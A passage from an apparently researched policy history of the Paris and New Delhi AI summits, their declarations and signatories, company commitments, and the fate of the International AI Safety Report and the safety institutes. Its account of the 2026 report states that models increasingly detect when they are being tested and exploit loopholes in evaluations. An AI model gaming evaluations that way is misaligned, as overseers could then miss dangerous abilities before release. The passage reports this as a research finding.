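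Governments gave her concern about public debate the least attention. They addressed it in half a sentence of their joint text, where they promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity".

### The Paris Statement

Macron's office published the agreed text on 11 February as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In it, the signatories named six priorities:

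- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- a good effect on jobs and labour markets
- sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

They then described three actions: the public-interest platform that became Current AI, a discussion of AI and energy, and a planned network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. They presented the energy discussion as the summits' first "in a multi-stakeholder format", a necessary qualification because ministers had already discussed energy in Seoul.

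Safety comes in the fifth of six numbered paragraphs and takes up three sentences. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only work they promised to continue was on information integrity and transparency.

The text does not refer to frontier AI, catastrophic or severe harm, weapons, or loss of control. It also omits the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition had come out less than two weeks earlier. The signatories instead supported a planned UN scientific panel. Of the three projects that Dennis and colleagues wanted governments to renew, only the company commitments appear. The risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to work on before Paris are also missing. On the wording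 alone, this is the sharpest break in the series up to that point, since even the vague leaders' declaration in Seoul had supported the safety institutes.

Delegations probably had little chance to change the summit statement in Paris. By 7 February, three days before the summit opened, EU officials were circulating the text as one "to be adopted" there, according to a note in the Council of the European Union's file *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that a leaked draft was "the talk of the town" on the first morning.

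### Who signed

Published counts of the countries that signed the summit declaration range from 57 to 61. The best figure for the day of the summit is 58, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. It comes from the list in the French version of the text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), dated 11 February. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same list.

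The English version that Macron's office released on the same date has 73 entries, because it also includes organisations such as the UN, the OECD and Hugging Face. It lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia, which brings the number of countries down to 57. By 12 February the Emirati state news agency was reporting 61 countries (Aletihad, *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France*, 2025). Late signatures may explain the difference.

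France brought more countries into the series. The 58 that signed in Paris included 22 of the 28 countries that took part at Bletchley and 36 that did not. Of those 36, 21 are EU members, and the EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration as a body. The other 15, including Cambodia, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Senegal, South Africa and Uruguay, had not taken part at Bletchley either directly or through the EU. The number of African countries rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris. China, which had not adopted the ministers' text in Seoul, signed in Paris.

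### Why Britain and the United States refused

The six Bletchley countries missing from the list are Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley countries besides Britain and the United States refused to sign, but a country's absence from the list doesn't prove that it refused.

The British government said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives "in the UK's national interest" and that it was joining others at the summit.

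The British complaint fits the text, which doesn't mention national security. But the signatories limited their statement to civil uses of AI and noted that earlier summits had done the same. Britain had written about biological and cyber threats within that limit in 2023, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the Paris text leaves them out.

The American government gave Reuters no immediate reason for not signing the statement. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that Washington did not want it to refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text omits existential risk but covers the other two at length, so if the report is right, France accepted at most one of the three conditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentioned widespread speculation that American officials disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

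### Vice President Vance's argument

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest statement of the American position in his speech on 11 February, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Reuters reported that he set aside AI safety as the theme of an earlier conference and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

Vance argued that AI was the start of a new industrial revolution, with gains in jobs, healthcare and national security, and that governments were too cautious about it. In the opening of his speech, reproduced in The Spectator's *Read*, he said conferences like this one tended to be "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". He argued that restricting AI now would hold back its benefits and unfairly help established companies. He told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him calling instead for building,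 "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities" for future chips.

Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises Vance's four priorities: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and ensuring that workers benefit from its growth. Vance disagreed with some industry leaders about AI's effect on work, saying that it would "never replace human beings" and would make them more productive (quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*).

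Vance discussed security as a contest between states. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accuses authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and promises to block them. This was awkward for the summit's organisers, who had worked to get both China and the United States to attend.

Vance's supporters saw his speech as a change of direction. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed it as a rejection of European-style, risk-averse regulation. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, also approved, but noted Vance's caveat, which many reports left out, that he did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

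Vance's argument was mainly directed at European law. It did not fit the summits, because Bletchley and Seoul had produced voluntary promises and no regulation. Someone could accept everything he said about the cost of regulation and still want governments to test new models for dangerous abilities. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly suggested that the Trump administration would accept narrow cooperation on security more easily than broad rules across the economy.

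### Was the broader agenda worth it?

Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Participating organisations hastily arranged presentations on emerging threats and on the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the summit's organisers put the discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. He also wrote that delegates heard existential risk dismissed as science fiction from the opening address onward.

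"Excised" is about right for the declaration but too strong for the preparations, since the trust group had worked on malicious use and cybersecurity for months. Ó hÉigeartaigh attended having expected the Bletchley work to remain central, but the other evidence mostly supports him. CSIS also found that the discussion of loss of control took place in side events, and reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged governments not to sign.

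Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement, he thanked the French government but asked for more focus and urgency because the technology was advancing so fast. Among other subjects, he wanted the next summit to address disruption to jobs, which he thought could be the largest change to the labour market in human history, and he asked governments to measure it. France had given work its own track at the summit, and the signatories had just agreed to create observatories for this purpose. On jobs, he and the organisers disagreed mainly about how soon the issue would matter.

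The organisers had a serious case for widening the agenda. The people and groups they consulted around the world had said they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI services and wanted a say in how companies design them and governments govern them. The Bletchley organisers had given most countries no such say and had mostly left out unions. In Paris, Christy Hoffman, the head of the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned delegates that AI could become an engine of inequality. Dennis and colleagues, who cared most about safety, also accepted that the wider scope had made room for important conversations and could bring in emerging AI powers such as India, though they warned it might dilute the original focus.

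Some observers thought the change was overdue. An article from eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries benefit from online trade, called Paris a success because it had moved the debate from AI safety to innovation and the public good. In *The Paris AI Summit*, an article from Oxford's ethics institute, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from existential threats but called the result a missed opportunity for global governance.

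That last verdict is the most damaging to the organisers because it came from people who agreed with their choice of subject. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". The summit produced only a plan for more research on jobs, and the signatories promised nothing specific on discrimination, so France did not trade work on catastrophic risk for firm action on either. The broader agenda did bring in more countries and produce a funded foundation, but neither required France to leave the Safety Report and the safety institutes out of the statement, which could have covered them in a sentence each.

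Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the summits should stop trying to cover everything. He advised against steering the next one back toward Bletchley's goals and proposed separate meetings on frontier security, an approach Macron turned to in 2026. The signatories named four coming events for following up on their promises: a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO forum on AI ethics, China's World AI Conference and the UN's AI for Good summit. None of these dealt mainly with frontier risk, and the signatories did not name the next summit in the series, in India.

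## India in 2026: development, access and diffusion

France had already turned the series toward investment and public-interest AI, and India went further. It held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. The organisers used "impact" to mean what people gain from AI in farming, health, education and public services, and were less interested in who was building the most capable models.

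S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, had explained why a few months earlier. He called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was concerned that poorer countries would miss this opportunity, whereas the British organisers in 2023 had worried about what frontier AI might do.

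*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, describes the summit as India's bid for a "third way" between the major AI powers. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from CPPR, a policy institute in Kochi, agrees that India wanted a place between the American and European approaches. But it puts India closer to the United States, because Indian officials talked much more about opportunity than risk and did not promote binding rules.

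### Seven working groups and the Indian programmes behind them

The organisers split the preparation among seven working groups, called chakras. More than 100 countries took part, according to the Indian government, and some helped to lead the groups. IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth* lists the Netherlands and Indonesia as co-chairs of the group on economic growth.

Eight days before the summit, the government's Press Information Bureau published *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), which matched each group to programmes India was already running. The last column of this table adds the initiatives in the final declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

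| Working group | Aim | Indian programmes the government cited | Initiative in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to training, and help for workers whose jobs change | Support for 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that works for varied communities | Bhashini, a language platform covering 36 written and 22 spoken languages | A platform for exchanging knowledge on social uses of AI |
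| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | A new national safety institute and 13 projects on responsible AI | Trusted AI Commons |
| Science | Wider participation in AI-assisted research | Weather forecasting that combines AI with older methods | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources | Data-centre growth, with investment from Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |
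| Democratising AI Resources | Fair access to computing power, data and models | Subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Development and Social Good | Wider use of applications that already work | Farm advice, disease detection and court translation | Global AI Impact Commons |

The agenda was largely an international version of India's own AI policy. Users could rent AI chips through an Indian government portal for less than 100 rupees an hour (a little over a dollar), which the government said was under half the global price. The charter on democratic diffusion included the same idea of affordable access, but it does not oblige any country to subsidise chips.

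India's language and farming programmes gave it practical experience to share. One voice chatbot, which works in 11 regional languages, helps farmers use a government income scheme. It was handling more than 20,000 queries a day and had answered over 9.5 million in total.

Most of the paper's figures are counts of queries, datasets, chips or students. Although the summit was about impact, the government reported little about what people had gained. An exception was its claim that AI advice had raised farm productivity by as much as 30 to 50% in selected projects.

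The efficiency group was an awkward match. The government listed a projected rise in data-centre capacity, from about 960 megawatts to 9.2 gigawatts by 2030, as one of its "measurable outcomes" in efficient AI. That almost tenfold increase has nothing to do with whether each system uses less energy.

### What the Safe and Trusted AI group produced

Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the Safe and Trusted AI group, which held a closed meeting in December, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). The group's main proposal was a shared collection of testing tools for countries that could not afford to develop their own. IBEF, a body that promotes Indian business, called this the "AI Safety Commons" before the summit, but by February the name had changed to the Trusted AI Commons.

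The group began by observing that governments broadly agree on principles for responsible AI, but many lack the tools, staff and technical support to apply them. CPPR describes the proposed solution as an open collection of benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Each country could take what it needed and fit it into its own rules.

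India would host a small secretariat for the commons, and a steering group would meet informally twice a year. By the end of February, UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the framework, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain, but not the United States.

The project's secretariat matters because the summit series doesn't have one. With India hosting the secretariat, the project can continue even if the next summit host isn't interested, but it then depends on India's interest.

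Such a commons could hold tests for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, but the group seems to have mainly had other uses in mind. CPPR gives the example of a country such as Nigeria or Tanzania checking whether an AI system its government wants to buy is fair. This helps countries that buy AI, but does much less about the risks that concerned governments at Bletchley, which depend on how a few developers build and test their most capable models. Some observers were also unsatisfied with how it addressed everyday harms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* called technical tools necessary but too narrow, and asked for reforms that also covered social, legal and political issues.

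### What governments agreed to

The New Delhi Declaration is short, with a preamble, a section for each working group and a conclusion. In most sections, governments make a general statement about the benefits of AI and then "take note of" an initiative, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

A government could endorse the declaration without joining any of the initiatives. Countries signed up for those separately, and far fewer did. CPPR counts 22 countries backing the charter, 24 backing the reskilling principles, and 20 countries and UNICEF backing an alliance on inclusion. At Bletchley, too, a large group had agreed on a description and a small one had agreed to act. In New Delhi, however, the small groups formed around access and skills, and countries chose which to join.

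The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped particular groups, such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry follows a standard format and lists the project's results, its partners, and the money and staff it needed. Singh and colleagues describe the entry on Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal traditions. They think the commons could help countries learn from each other, but they warn that without steady funding and regular updates it could become an unreliable archive. They also suggest adding failed projects, since governments learn little about what to avoid from success stories alone.

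Only the third of the seven sections covers risk. Governments wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the basis of public trust and that understanding the "potential security aspects" remains important, but they did not say what the security problems were. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation".

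The declaration leaves out frontier AI, catastrophic harm, weapons and loss of control. Singh and colleagues point out that the word "safety" does not appear. It also does not mention the safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report, the companies' Seoul promises or any earlier summit, whereas the Paris signatories had commended Bletchley and Seoul.

The 2026 declaration is also weak on present harms. It omits fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight, all of which were in the Bletchley Declaration, and does not mention human rights. The groups that had accused Britain of ignoring everyday dangers in favour of remote ones therefore got less from this declaration than from Bletchley's.

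Two section titles also changed between the working groups and the declaration. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". Both changes removed a word unwelcome in Washington. Vice President Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and US officials had reportedly disliked the Paris summit's language on inclusion.

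### Who signed, and when

Delegations had at least some time to consider the text. EU officials circulated a revised draft on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, according to the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The organisers had planned to finish on Friday 20 February, but TIME reported that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, put off publishing the declaration and its signatories until Saturday. He expected at least 70 signatories. The delay was probably meant to give governments more time to sign.

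The total kept growing after that, so published figures differ according to their date:

- On 21 February, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 endorsements. These came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026).
- On 24 February the total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported.
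- On 2 March it was 92, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026).

The foreign ministry's list also has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia seems to have been the last to join. It is the only country the 24 February report does not account for among those added since an earlier list, the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Several accounts, including that of Singh and colleagues, give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

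The New Delhi text had the widest support of any in the series. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 signed it, all except Nigeria and Türkiye, compared with 22 in Paris. The number of African signatories rose from seven in Paris to twelve, although South Africa, Nigeria and Djibouti had signed in Paris and are not on the New Delhi list. China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed. Governments with so little else in common could probably have agreed only on a text that committed them to very little.

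The most surprising signatory was the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit that his country would "totally reject" global governance of AI. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, suggests that the Trump administration might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

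The Americans may have supported the New Delhi declaration simply because they had less to object to. They had reportedly wanted existential risk, the UN and the environment kept out of the Paris statement. The New Delhi text doesn't mention the first two, and it treats the environment mainly as a reason to build efficient systems. Relations between the two governments were also improving. At the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip supply chains. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) took this as a sign of warmer ties after a dispute over Russian oil. It is plausible that Indian officials changed the wording to win American support, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

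Britain's signature is harder to explain from the text. In Paris, Britain objected over global governance and national security, but the New Delhi declaration has less on governance than the Paris text and only a vague sentence on security.

### What the companies promised

On 19 February, 13 companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names 11 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The title closely follows that of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, with "Impact" in place of "Safety", but the two sets of commitments have little in common.

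In the first commitment, the companies agreed to publish anonymised, combined figures on how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. A government deciding which workers to retrain would like to know which tasks people already hand to AI, and the companies have much of that information. After the Paris summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for better measurement of job disruption. However, each company decides what to release, so it could withhold figures that would alarm workers or regulators.

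The second commitment, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is about evaluating AI in different languages and cultures (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) called it the first of its kind, credited it to years of research and campaigning, and noted that it was not binding.

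Multilingual testing is also somewhat relevant to severe risks, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its developers have barely tested, and someone seeking dangerous help could exploit this. Still, the commitments set no danger level at which a company must stop, and Fortune's description of them as "safety commitments" uses "safety" loosely. The companies also already had a commercial reason to do what they promised, since selling AI in more languages is good business.

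According to the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), companies can report on their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme run by the OECD. This is a sensible choice because the scheme already exists and doesn't depend on the next host. But companies choose what to disclose, and they face no penalty for failing to keep a promise.

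### The crowd and the money

The government claimed about 600,000 in-person visitors and delegations from more than 100 countries and 20 international organisations (Digital India, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). Brookings put attendance at 300,000. The larger figure may count daily admissions instead of individual visitors. Krishnan said the summit was deliberately open to the public to give more people access to leading figures in AI. Brookings, whose writers attended, reported great excitement among young engineers but found the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". It had over 300 exhibitors in ten pavilions.

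Twenty-two heads of state or government attended, according to Singh and colleagues. NBC News reported in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* that neither the United States nor China sent one.

Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, while the figure in early March was over $200 billion. Most of either total came from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance Industries, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises, which promised $100 billion by 2035. In Paris, by contrast, about half of the French total came from two foreign investors.

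Some of the investment was not new. Singh and colleagues list a $15 billion Google data-centre project in Visakhapatnam among the announcements that followed the government's push for investment, but the Press Information Bureau had already cited the project on 8 February. It is also too early to know whether a pledge that runs to 2035 will be met.

The pledges were also hard to reconcile with "Planet", one of the summit's three guiding principles. An essay in the Carnegie India collection estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most of the data centres are in cities already short of water. India had just endorsed voluntary principles on resource-efficient AI, but the essay found no binding environmental conditions on the construction of data centres.

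### Access as a condition of fair governance

The case for India's agenda concerns fair governance as well as development. The South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, argues that rules on AI come from many separate forums where those countries have little influence. A country without computing power, data or trained staff has to accept systems that others designed and cannot test them itself. On this view, governance cannot be fair until more countries can take part in it, so access comes first. The South Centre reported that speakers at the summit wanted innovators from developing countries to be "co-creators" of AI instead of consumers. It also wanted the UN's new scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI to build on the summit's results.

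The argument for wider access is persuasive for everyday uses of AI. A health ministry that can test a diagnostic system in its own patients' languages is better placed to reject a bad one. The argument is weaker on catastrophic risk. Even with cheap chips, Kenya and Peru would not know whether a laboratory in California had checked if its next model could help someone make biological weapons, and both countries would be exposed if something went wrong. They would still have their own reasons to want frontier risk on the agenda.

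The summit also produced little funding for access. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in New Delhi for a $3 billion global fund for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. That is about 1.5% of the private investment announced for India, yet governments did not mention the fund in their declaration.

Critics also objected to the number of aims. The official list, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, has 12 documents, including texts on child safety, climate and "human flourishing". The Atlantic Council agreed that the themes "cast a wide net", though it thought most of them were problems that countries needed to solve together. That is a fair defence of each theme on its own, but every collection, network and alliance needs staff and money after the summit, and officials with a dozen projects to maintain may let the less popular ones lapse.

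The reliance on voluntary promises drew criticism even from supporters of India's aims. CPPR praised the Trusted AI Commons but warned of a wide gap between what governments had proclaimed and what they had committed to. It also quoted Amnesty International's complaint that AI summits produce "soft governance instruments". Before the summit, *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, had recommended voluntary but accountable mechanisms. The summit's commitments were voluntary, and those on usage and language come closest to being accountable, because the companies have somewhere to report.

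The most serious criticism was that the agenda suited industry. Technology executives met heads of government at a roundtable and in the leaders' plenary, while unions, human rights groups and other civil society organisations had no equivalent forum. The summit paid little attention to the concentration of the AI market in a few companies. According to CPPR, Mozilla was one of the few organisations to hold a panel on competition. Mozilla's head of global policy, Linda Griffin, warned that "dependency-oriented partnerships are not true partnerships".

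Her warning applies to access. Kratsios offered American chips, cloud services and models as a way to gain "strategic autonomy", and the American government brought new financing to help countries buy them. A country that accepts may get better AI sooner, but it will depend on foreign suppliers for prices, updates and permission to use the technology. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) saw an old pattern in which countries in the Global South offer their land, resources and populations to help other people's AI grow. Brookings was less worried. It considers complete independence impossible for most countries, and it praised India for building useful services on technology it does not fully control.

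India has more bargaining power than most of the countries it spoke for, because of its huge market, conglomerates that can promise $100 billion and a government able to subsidise computing. A smaller country that copies its approach may end up as just a customer.

Frontier risk came up in New Delhi, but not in the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report, and research groups held sessions on testing, where speakers said models were becoming too capable for existing benchmarks to measure. For the second summit in a row, though, governments did not mention the report in their joint text.

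## What became of the International AI Safety Report and the safety institute network

The International AI Safety Report and the safety institutes both continued, although neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions them. A full edition of the report appeared shortly before each of those summits. The institutes formed a network, which has met every year since and finished its first joint guidance in 2026.

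### The Safety Report from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the scientific review promised at Bletchley, which CSIS described as a two-part "State of the Science" report. Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit, and the second on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi.

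AI systems were improving so quickly that the team also published two shorter updates between the full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered advances in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and new evidence that AI systems were difficult to monitor and control.

The report's updates did not coincide with a summit, so its writers can evidently publish without one. But they timed both full editions for summits, and the next summit, in Geneva, is not due until June 2027. If they wait for it, governments will go sixteen months without a new full edition.

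### Who pays for it, writes it and nominates its experts

The British government commissioned the Safety Report and provides most of its support staff. The secretariat is based in Britain's safety institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff there and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

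The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) promised that the UK would provide the secretariat until participating countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". It gave no budget and did not mention any payments from other governments. A year later the secretariat was still in Britain.

Bengio has final responsibility for the content, which Britain does not control. He leads more than 30 writers, most of whom work at universities and research organisations. The writers do not recommend policies. Each participating government nominates one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, who comments on drafts but cannot decide what goes in. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Civil society groups also review drafts, as do companies including Anthropic,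 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries nominated experts, as did the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The 29 are Mexico, New Zealand and every country that took part at Bletchley except the United States. They still include China, which did not adopt the ministers' text in Seoul, and Türkiye, which is missing from the Paris and New Delhi lists. The panel has therefore kept the original group together better than any summit declaration since Bletchley, though nominating an expert commits a government to much less than signing a joint text.

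The United States had supported the first full edition. Bengio confirmed that the US government commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which was named on the 2025 edition, did not explain why. The decision had little effect on the content, since researchers from Stanford, MIT and other American universities still helped to write it. But the Safety Report lost some authority, because most of the leading AI developers are American.

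### What the 2026 edition concluded about catastrophic risk

The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, while the summits were widening theirs. The 2026 edition concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and cited the Bletchley Declaration in support. It dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects but kept jobs and human autonomy. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, one reason was to avoid duplicating the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs.

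The International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that they were improving in relevant abilities, such as working autonomously. It had also become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

Some of the evidence on biological and chemical weapons came from the developers' own decisions. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. These decisions do not prove that a novice could succeed. The International AI Safety Report also found it hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back.

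The International AI Safety Report had firmer evidence on cyberattacks. Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is still uncertain.

The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may be exposed to serious harm. The report is meant to help governments make a better-informed choice.

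The Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025, and some of it has dated quickly. By November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, was describing public anxiety over "out-of-control" AI agents. The Safety Report uses "loss of control" only where there is no clear way to regain control, so an incident that developers can contain does not count. Even so, its conclusion about "current systems" is best read as a judgement on the models of 2025.

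### How the Paris and New Delhi summits treated it

In Paris, the discussion of the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. A commentary in The Straits Times blamed American pressure more than the French hosts for sidelining discussions of risk.

India's treatment of the second edition was less consistent. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, wrote one of its forewords. He drew attention to model testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to take certain steps if a model crosses a threshold. He also wrote that India, as host, had "a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts". Less than three weeks later his government published a declaration that contained none of these ideas.

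The Indian drafters may have left the Safety Report out of the declaration because India wanted about 90 governments to endorse the text, including the United States, which had just declined to back the report. There is no direct evidence for this, but Vaishnaw's foreword, which he could sign without other governments' agreement, suggests that the omission was not due to ignorance or hostility.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was also cautious. He wrote in his foreword about trust, adoption and growth, and did not mention weapons or loss of control. The British government, which pays for the secretariat, was describing the work in much the same terms as the summit hosts.

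Governments commissioned the Safety Report to inform their decisions, but no summit declaration since Seoul has asked them to discuss its findings or say what they will do about them. Officials can still use the report at home, but ministers have no joint occasion to explain why they haven't used it.

### From a promise in Seoul to a network

Britain and the United States created the first two safety institutes in November 2023. By the Seoul summit six months later, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own, according to CSIS, and the EU had suggested that its AI Office could do the same job. In a statement of intent attached to the leaders' declaration, ten countries and the EU agreed that these bodies would cooperate.

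The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its mission statement (2024) lists the founding members as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not founding members, although the European Commission was. Kenya joined without having signed it.

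Some members had little to contribute at first. France created its institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened. Australia announced one in November 2025, a year after joining the network, with just under A$30 million in funding over four years.

The network had the same ten members in 2026 as at its launch, while the summits had added dozens of countries. The first three hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, could each have reported to a summit on their own institutes' work in the network. India, the fourth host, announced its own safety institute in January 2025 but is not a member of the network, and neither are the next two hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. China is also outside it.

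Britain and the United States have cooperated most closely on testing. In April 2024 they agreed to run at least one joint test, and their institutes later tested a model together before its release, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. In July 2025 the whole network held an exercise on testing AI agents, focused on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

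### New names in London, Washington and San Diego

The British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and the network followed in December.

| Body | Original name | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (October 2026) |
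| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

Britain made its change within days of the Paris summit. Observers took it as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or free speech. That was a loss for people worried about everyday harms, but it mattered much less for catastrophic risk, because biological and cyber attacks are security problems.

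The American change was more substantial. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said when he announced it that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists voluntary standards on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the misuse of chemical technologies among the centre's new tasks, so it kept much of the original work on weapons. But it was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and loss of control was not on the list. According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the centre would also represent the United States in international discussions.

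In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The American institute was renamed for the second time soon afterwards, from CAISI to CAISSI, for reasons unrelated to its work.

### The American institute's troubles

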